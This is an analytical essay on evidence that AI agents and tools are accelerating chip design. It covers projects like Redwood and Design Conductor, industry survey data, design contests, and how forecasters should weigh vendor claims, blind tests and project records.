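Nvidia's product will also have improved by the time Redwood could be sold. According to Buntz, a software upgrade had already raised the module's peak performance about 1.7 times, from 40 to 67 trillion operations per second. If the baseline was a module without the upgrade, old software could account for most of Redwood's lead in throughput. Nvidia has since announced the Jetson Orin Nano 2, which it expects to sell in the first half of 2027. Nvidia promises twice the performance of the upgraded module, or the same performance for 40% less power. If Architect Labs used the upgraded module as its baseline, Redwood's lead in efficiency would shrink from 3.4 times to about 2 times against the successor, and its throughput would be slightly lower than the successor's. Nvidia's figures are promises too, but Redwood has no manufacturing date.

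Architect Labs also reports that Qwen, an open language model, helped design the next Redwood while running on the current one, and calls this an early step toward recursive self-improvement. The same model could have given the same help running on any other chip. The feedback loop in the forecasts requires the new chip to give designers computation they would otherwise lack, and one FPGA adds almost none. The analyst Peddie describes the project as "a prototype and a projection" in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*.

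### Design Conductor

Verkor, the company behind the Design Conductor agent, has published more detail about its methods and failures than Architect Labs or the large vendors. The useful part for the forecast is the list of what the first version, which built the small processor core, could not do without an expert.

Krishna and colleagues found that the agent needed a very tightly written specification. Theirs asked for an average of no more than 1.5 clock cycles per instruction. When they left that limit out, the agent sometimes built a much slower processor. Someone who knows processors has to recognize that the limit is needed.

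The agent also reasoned poorly about hardware. It sometimes treated RTL as a program that runs line by line, and once concluded that fewer dependent lines of code would give a shorter signal path. When a design missed its clock target, the agent began to rebuild the pipeline instead of looking for a simpler cause. These errors were eventually corrected using timing reports from the layout tools, but this took extra time and computation. Krishna and colleagues conclude that experienced architects must still guide such systems.

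The core is a small part of a product. The brief left out caches, and Krishna and colleagues describe testing the core with programs such as CoreMark, a standard benchmark for small processors. A company would still have to add the memory system and the connections to the rest of a chip, lay out the design with a factory's own files, and pass that factory's final checks.

*Design Conductor 2.0* reports progress on several of these weaknesses. Using models from April 2026, the agent wrote its own specification for VerTQ, an accelerator for a method that compresses the data a language model keeps in memory while generating text. It chose an architecture that suited the FPGA and rebuilt large parts of the design when its operators changed the clock target. It also found and fixed an error in its exponentiation circuit.

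VerTQ is still a modest design. It runs at 125 MHz, and *Design Conductor 2.0* estimates its area at 5.7 square millimetres on a 16-nanometre process. Jalapeño's main die covers roughly 840 square millimetres on a far denser process. The agent's brief also excluded all error handling, which a chip for a car or a data centre would need.

Verification limited the agent as it limits human teams. Verkor had few simulation servers, so the complete test of a 36-layer model used a context of only 64 tokens. Testing a context of 32,000 tokens would have needed an emulator or a server farm. Verification and meeting the clock target used the most computation. Even a single circuit that adds and subtracts 32-bit numbers took the agent about nine hours, mostly for testing.

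In one of its quickest jobs, the agent added a new function to an existing network switch in under four hours. That time excludes the work of an expert, who had already decided the packet format, the buffers and even the number of adders given in the agent's instructions. *Design Conductor 2.0* calls human review "the major bottleneck" and advises designers to settle the main targets for power, performance and area before the agent starts.

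*LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026) describes an independent project that divided the work in a similar way. People set the goals, suggested the main architectural ideas, approved the work and decided when to stop, while agents wrote and tested the code. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), a survey, calls VerTQ the most direct example of an agent designing AI hardware and notes that tests on AI accelerators remain scarce. It also cites a controlled study in which loosely organised agents did worse at writing RTL than a model answering once from a careful prompt.

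Krishna and colleagues predict that teams with such agents will tape out the most complex chips in 3–6 months instead of today's 18–36. The two figures may not end at the same point, because their paper first gives 18–36 months as the time to bring a chip to market, which includes manufacture and testing. If those stages take 30% of the total, as in Wang's model, a chip with a 3–6 month design phase would reach the market after about 8–17 months. That would halve the time, whereas the prediction suggests a sixfold reduction. The prediction also needs faster layout, the stage where vendors claim the smallest gains, because layout and integration alone take 3.6–7.2 months in an 18–36 month project. Even Jalapeño, with Broadcom's help, took nine months from first RTL to tape-out.

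### Delays and first-silicon success across the industry

If agents were already shortening whole projects, fewer projects should be late and more chips should work the first time they are made, unless managers had used the saved time for something else. The longest-running evidence on this is a survey that Siemens and Wilson Research Group have repeated since 2007.

| Survey | Custom-chip projects behind schedule | First chip worked |
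|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 66% | not given here, because the recruitment method changed |
| 2024 | 75% | 14.4% |
| 2026 | "most" | 5% |

Siemens' *Part 12*, a blog post on the 2022 survey, reports that 66% of projects were late. Sigasi, a maker of software for hardware engineers, cites a figure of 75% from the 2024 report, and slides in Siemens' *Questa One SFV VF 2025* (2025) likewise show one project in four on schedule. The rise is weak evidence of a worsening trend because in 2024 the organisers stopped recruiting from industry mailing lists and began to use a sample provider. Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* warns against treating results from before and after the change as equivalent.

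The 2024 and 2026 surveys used the same method, so the fall in first-silicon success from 14.4% to 5% is more reliable. In 2026, 320 of the 604 participants worked on custom chips, so 5% is about 16 people. Sampling error would allow a range of about 3% to 8%, which is too narrow to explain the fall. The mix of projects may explain part of it, because Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* reports more participants from processor and AI accelerator projects, which are among the hardest to get right.

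Harry Foster, who leads the survey, declines to name a single cause. Siemens EDA published his view that chips have become systems of hardware, firmware and security features, and that failures increasingly come from interactions among these parts. A block can pass all its tests and still fail once real software runs on the whole chip. A 40-fold faster validation loop for RTL finds logic errors sooner, but it may never test the conditions in which these failures appear.

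The survey does not show that AI has failed to help with verification, even though most participants already use it there. Siemens EDA defined AI broadly enough to include machine-learning methods that predate language models. Design complexity may also have grown faster than the tools improved, so the results might have been worse without AI.

The survey also came too early to measure the newest agents. A participant can report first-silicon success only after a chip has come back from the factory. A chip that came back in mid-2026 taped out around the start of that year, so its team did most of the verification in 2025. Cadence launched its ChipStack agent in February 2026, Synopsys made its 50-fold claim in July, and the survey appeared on 8 September. Synopsys expects to make its newest agent platform generally available only by the end of 2026 (Downing, 2026, *Synopsys debuts Autopilot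 platform for developing chips autonomously using AI*). On a 24-month schedule, a project that began with ChipStack in February 2026 would tape out in mid-2027 and finish testing its first chips in early 2028. If the survey still appears every two years, the 2028 edition will be the first that can include such projects.

Even then, the share of late projects will be an ambiguous measure, because a project is late only against its own plan. Managers who trust the new agents will promise earlier dates, so the share could stay at three quarters even if every project gets shorter. Optimistic planning affects first-silicon success less, though a team in a hurry may still send a design to the factory after running fewer tests.

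## Which evidence would be persuasive

Surveys of late projects can't separate the effect of AI from changes in the chips, and outsiders can't check most of the figures companies report. Five kinds of test would give clearer answers. The quickest is a contest that a few universities can run in half a year, and the slowest is a set of project records that takes about six years to compile.

### A contest on hidden designs

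A contest run by an organiser with no stake in the result would be persuasive. The organiser would collect designs that no entrant has seen, give every entrant the same hardware and time, run the submitted programs and route every layout. The results would show which method makes the best layouts for a given amount of computing.

The organiser has to run the programs because researchers who score their own work do it in different ways. Rana, Bacchav and colleagues (2026) recount in *Benchmarker* that Patrick Madden, a co-author, began collecting published placement results more than 25 years ago and found that they made no sense together. He asked a dozen research groups how they computed their results. All of them claimed to use the standard method, but no standard existed, and differences in file format alone could change a result fourfold. In 2005 the International Symposium on Physical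 Design (ISPD), a conference on chip layout, started contests in which independent experts test the programs, and Madden credits these contests with rapid progress. In Communications of the ACM's *Updates Spark Uproar*, Markov similarly contrasts AlphaChip with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which many academic groups validated in an open competition.

The 2026 ISPD contest, described in *Post-Placement Buffering and Sizing Contest* (Kahng, Kang and colleagues, 2026), comes close to this test. Entrants improved a finished placement by resizing gates and adding buffers, which strengthen signals on long wires. The organisers used eight public and four hidden designs of 15,000 to 1.4 million cells on an academic model of a 7-nanometre process. They gave each program one GPU and 16 processor cores, deducted points for slow programs, and disqualified layouts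 that changed the circuit's function.

The contest still falls short in three ways. The organisers scored layouts after global routing, with an idealised clock network. They derived all four hidden designs from two public ones by changing the clock target, the density and the blocked areas. They compared entrants with OpenROAD's own optimiser rather than a commercial tool.

Even these mild changes affected the ranking. In the results ISPD published, the overall winner led on seven of the eight public designs but on only one of the four hidden ones. Another team, which isn't among the top three overall, led on the other three hidden designs. A split this uneven would arise by chance about once in 15 contests even if the hidden designs were no different from the public ones, so this is only a hint that the winner had tuned its program to the public designs.

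Equal budgets don't make a result persuasive if the score is a proxy. Hudson River Trading and Partcl ran a macro placement challenge that allowed an hour per design and ranked entrants by Google's proxy cost on public IBM circuits. Naveen Venkat explains in *How team Archgen Ranked First in the HRT (Hudson River Trading)* that his team cut its average proxy cost from about 1.4–1.5 to 0.95. The team tested more than 11 million candidate moves and concentrated on congestion once it saw that wirelength made up less than a tenth of the score. The work was skilful, but the lower score doesn't show that any of the 17 circuits would run faster.

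AI agents now also compete in contests such as Xilinx's *Agentic FPGA Backend Optimization Competition*, where they try to raise the clock speed of existing FPGA designs, some of them hidden. An agent has an hour and a small budget for language-model calls, at least a dollar per design, and loses a tenth of its gain for each dollar or hour it uses. It scores zero unless the design is fully routed and still behaves correctly in simulation. Xilinx's example agent raised clock speed by 12% on average over twelve public designs. It ran out of time on the two largest, where it gained 0% and 5%. These gains are all measured against the supplied design, so they don't show whether the agent does better than a specialist.

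A contest on hidden designs would cost little in computing if the designs were small. Running each method six times on each of ten designs gives 60 runs per method, nearly enough to detect a 1% gain in clock speed. At Chen and Han's 3.7 hours per run and the $3.21 an hour that Cheng and colleagues give for a cloud server, those runs would cost about $700 per entrant. Finding realistic designs that nobody has seen is harder, because companies own the best ones. Vendors of commercial tools would also have to let the organisers publish results for those tools, or the winner may have beaten only other academic programs.

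### One chip through two flows

A contest can't show what AI adds at a company that already has specialists and tuned tools. To measure that, the company would take one chip through design twice, once with the AI step and once without. Both flows would start from the same frozen RTL and use the same process, deadline and computing budget. The company would assign engineers to the flows at random, and a reviewer who doesn't know which flow produced which layout would compare the signoff results.

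Doing this for a whole chip would be slow. David Chinnery of Siemens explains in the programme of ISPD (2026) that layout software is limited in practice to several million gates, because larger designs take weeks to run. A company could instead test ten blocks. Assuming each block takes two engineers a month, the extra flow would take 20 engineer-months, less than 1% of the labour in a two-year project with 200 engineers.

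Several things could still distort the result. Engineers using the two flows may share ideas, and those given the new tool may work harder to make it succeed. The flow "without AI" may also use machine learning, since vendors have built it into standard tools. The ten blocks may not be the ones that limit the chip's speed.

Google's blind ranking of 20 TPU blocks is the closest example, but Google did not publish the margins or the commercial tools' settings. ISPD's programme also includes GrandPlan, a floorplanning program by researchers at the University of Texas and Nvidia. On eight industrial designs of up to 25 million cells, it used up to 14% less wire than expert floorplans and took 1.2 hours on average. The designs are undisclosed and the gain is in wirelength, so the comparison is weak evidence about power, performance and area.

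Outsiders can check results more thoroughly on open designs. Cadence gave Cheng and colleagues permission to publish the scripts that run its tools, so anyone with a licence can repeat their placement comparison through to the final power, performance and area. That is the most reproducible evidence available, but none of their designs is an AI chip, and two of their three manufacturing processes are academic models.

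### Taking the AI-made parts out

Once a chip is finished, its engineers can replace each AI-made circuit with the best version that people or ordinary tools had produced, repeat the layout and measure the whole chip again. The AI's contribution to that chip is how much worse the chip gets. In the AlphaEvolve case, this test would have shown no contribution, because the synthesis software had found the same improvement.

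Comparing each AI-made block with the older circuit it replaced would be persuasive evidence, and it would not require a second design team. Suppose AI made five blocks and one layout run takes two days. Ten runs of both versions of each block would take 200 machine-days, or ten days on 20 machines. Engineers would also have to verify that the chip still works with the old circuits.

The AI's contribution will look too large if the only human version is an early draft, as OpenAI's "initial blocks" may have been, or if engineers later tuned the rest of the chip around the AI's version. Some circuits can't be swapped cleanly. For example, removing a multiplier that finishes one clock cycle sooner, like the one in Jalapeño, requires changes to the logic around it.

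OpenAI's area figures for whole units of Jalapeño resemble such a test, but they leave out the effect on the chip's power and speed. In its addendum to the *Nature* paper, Google removed one input to its method, the rough initial placement, on a single TPU block. A reader commenting on the article in Communications of the ACM objects that this block was only about 24% full, so even a careless floorplan might have done well. A removal test has to use a block that is hard to lay out.

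### Measuring finished silicon

Every test so far relies on predictions by design software. Outsiders can check those predictions by measuring manufactured chips. They would run standard workloads at several speeds, measure the power drawn instead of using the rated power, and test several chips, because manufacturing makes each one slightly different.

Independent testing of a chip on the market costs little more than the hardware. Epoch puts an Nvidia H100 at about $26,000. If a maker keeps its chip for itself, outside testers need the maker to grant access. The nearest example of such testing is SemiAnalysis's visit to OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied the performance figures.

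Such measurements show how good the product is but not how much of that is due to AI. A company could isolate the AI's contribution by putting a human-designed and an AI-designed version of the same circuit in a spare area of a chip it is already making. Engineers could then compare their speed and power use on the same silicon. This would measure any gain in that circuit but not its effect on the whole chip.

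### Project records over several generations

The feedback loop needs AI to contribute more with each generation of chips, and only records from several generations can show that directly. For every chip, the company would record engineer-hours by stage, the dates of first RTL and tape-out, its suppliers' hours, the cost of running AI agents, and the number of re-spins (revisions that need new masks). An auditor, or a customer with access under a confidentiality agreement, would check the records and publish the changes between generations as percentages.

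Companies already hold most of this information, so the main constraint is time. Three two-year generations take six years. Project length also varies for reasons other than AI. If it varies by 20% among comparable projects, an illustrative figure, the earlier sample-size formula gives 63 chips designed before AI and 63 after to detect a 10% shorter schedule. No company designs that many comparable chips. About four of each would be enough to detect a schedule cut in half.

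Changes in what a company designs can also hide or imitate a gain. The company may move work to a supplier, reuse more of its old blocks, or choose a more ambitious design because its tools have improved. The Siemens survey covers many companies, but its participants report their own results and change from one survey to the next. AMD saw OpenAI's work from the inside, as an informed customer would, but neither company published engineer-hours or schedules.

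### The minimum report for a claimed gain

Few companies will run all five tests, but a claimed gain can still be useful to a forecaster if it comes with five pieces of information. The last column of the table shows an invented claim about a placement tool.

| Item | What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Post-route PPA | Power, clock speed and area together, with the operating conditions | 3% less power, 0.5% faster clock, same area |
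| Runs and spread | All runs of both methods, including failures | 20 runs each; standard deviation 0.4% for power and 2% for the clock |
| Baseline | Version, tuning effort and number of routed attempts | Current commercial tool, tuned by two engineers for two weeks, with 20 attempts |
| Computing cost | Everything spent, including training | $2,000 against $50 |
| Share of the chip | Power or area of the affected blocks | 12% of the chip's power |

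The power saving is far larger than chance would produce, but the faster clock could easily be due to chance. The whole chip uses 0.36% less power, equal to about four days of progress in energy efficiency at Epoch's rate. A headline of "3% less power" would have implied about a month of progress.

Cheng and colleagues come closest to this standard. They state the version of each tool, the processor-hours, and the time their human experts took, which was under 12 hours per design. At the cloud prices they give, AlphaChip's 64 hours on the 45-nanometre BlackParrot would cost about $2,100 (at $33.06 an hour), and annealing's 11 hours about $36. Their main comparison lacks repeated layouts for each method.

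Persuasive evidence would count failed runs, because averaging only the successful ones makes a method that fails more often than its competitor look better than it is. In a table of routed results, *See it to Place it* discloses that one average covers only two runs because the third couldn't be routed.

Researchers working on open designs should also release the layouts. Rana and colleagues could not find out whether ChiPFormer, an AI placement method, beats the older RePlAce or loses badly to it, because two papers report very different scores for ChiPFormer and its placements aren't available. Lu, Liang and colleagues (2025) ran a contest on improving finished placements and required entrants to submit a list of changes that the organisers could replay.

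Confidentiality is a poor reason to leave out the rest. Cheng and colleagues protected a factory's confidential data by publishing their 12-nanometre results as ratios, and a chip company could do the same without revealing any of its RTL.

### How far each kind of evidence should move a forecaster

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's AI tool makes its chips at least 2% better than its best alternative would. To update that belief, the forecaster asks how likely the new evidence would be if the gain were real and how likely if it weren't. The ratio of these two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule gives:

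odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

A 30% chance that the gain is real means odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43. Suppose the company would announce a success 90% of the time if the gain were real and 75% of the time if it weren't, perhaps because some circuit always improves. The likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.75 = 1.2, which raises the odds to 0.51 and the probability to 34%. All the probabilities in the table are illustrative.

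| Evidence | Chance if the gain is real | Chance if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press claim | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 34% |
| Company declines to publish benchmark results | 70% | 90% | 0.78 | 25% |
| Claim with the full minimum report | 50% | 15% | 3.3 | 59% |
| Blind test finds the gain | 80% | 5% | 16 | 87% |
| Blind test finds it, and a second group confirms it | 64% | 1% | 64 | 96% |
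| Blind test finds no gain | 20% | 95% | 0.21 | 8% |

The fifth row gives the second group's test a ratio of only 4, because the two tests may share designs, tools and therefore mistakes.

Press claims add little evidence even in large numbers, because every vendor gains from announcing success. Ten claims with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 each would raise the belief from 30% to 73% if they were independent, but they are not, so the tenth adds almost nothing. At the ISPD meeting, for example, Ankur Gupta of Siemens credited AI with a tenfold rise in engineers' productivity, but his abstract gives no baseline. Siemens had a reason to make that claim whether or not its customers saw such a gain.

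A company's failure to share results is also weak evidence about whether its method works. Communications of the ACM asked Google and DeepMind for benchmark results on AlphaChip and did not get them. Critics rightly took this as a bad sign, but companies also keep good results private.

A forecaster who reaches 96% should be confident only that this tool gives this company a gain of that size. A single successful test is weak evidence about whether AI's contribution will grow, because the test is about as likely to succeed if the gain is a one-off as if it is the first of a series.

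### The cost of waiting and cheap early indicators

A forecaster who waits for six years of project records could notice acceleration too late. If AI designed chips instantly, each cycle of the feedback loop would take six to eight months, so nine to twelve cycles would pass in that time. Even at the ordinary rate of 49% a year, price-performance grows elevenfold in six years.

This is a good reason to act before the evidence is conclusive, but not to overrate weak evidence. If preparing for faster progress would fully prevent a loss ten times the cost of preparing, it is worth doing whenever that loss is more than 10% likely. Meanwhile, forecasters need evidence that arrives early and costs little to gather, even if each piece is weak.

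Contest scores are the easiest evidence to collect. MLCAD (2026), a contest on machine learning for chip design, invites entrants to have language models rewrite a design tool's algorithms for each circuit. In one task from RSI-Bench, a set of tasks for AI agents, an agent writes a program that chooses gate strengths, and the grader tests the program on designs the agent hasn't seen. Kahng and colleagues are considering scoring the 2027 ISPD contest both before and after routing. One year's winning score is weak evidence. A lead over the same fixed baseline that widens every year would be a warning that AI is speeding up chip design, especially if it appeared on large designs, since Xilinx's example agent ran out of time on circuits with only a few hundred thousand logic elements.

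Outsiders could also repeat OpenAI's test on small open-source processor cores whenever a new model appears, but with full layouts, a fixed area and a well-tuned human design for comparison. For small cores, this would cost at most about as much as a contest entry. It would show how quickly the models are improving, though not how they would perform on a commercial chip.

Comparing chips made on the same process gives evidence closer to the market. When a company improves performance per watt without moving to a new process, manufacturing can't explain much of the gain. A forecaster would still have to subtract the effects of shorter number formats and newer memory. If the remaining gain grew over two or three chips, AI-assisted design would be one plausible cause.

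The time between a company's tape-outs is also often public. OpenAI's next chip will allow an unusually good comparison with its first if Broadcom is again the partner and OpenAI again measures the time from the first RTL. The second chip should take less than the first one's nine months anyway, because the team can reuse its own code, so only a much shorter time would suggest that AI sped up the work.

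FPGA prototypes can provide evidence before the chip is made. Helena Krupnova of Synopsys explains in the ISPD programme that they are available six months or more before the first silicon. A customer or auditor could use one to count how many clock cycles AI-written logic needs for a real program, but could measure the chip's clock speed and power only once it was made.
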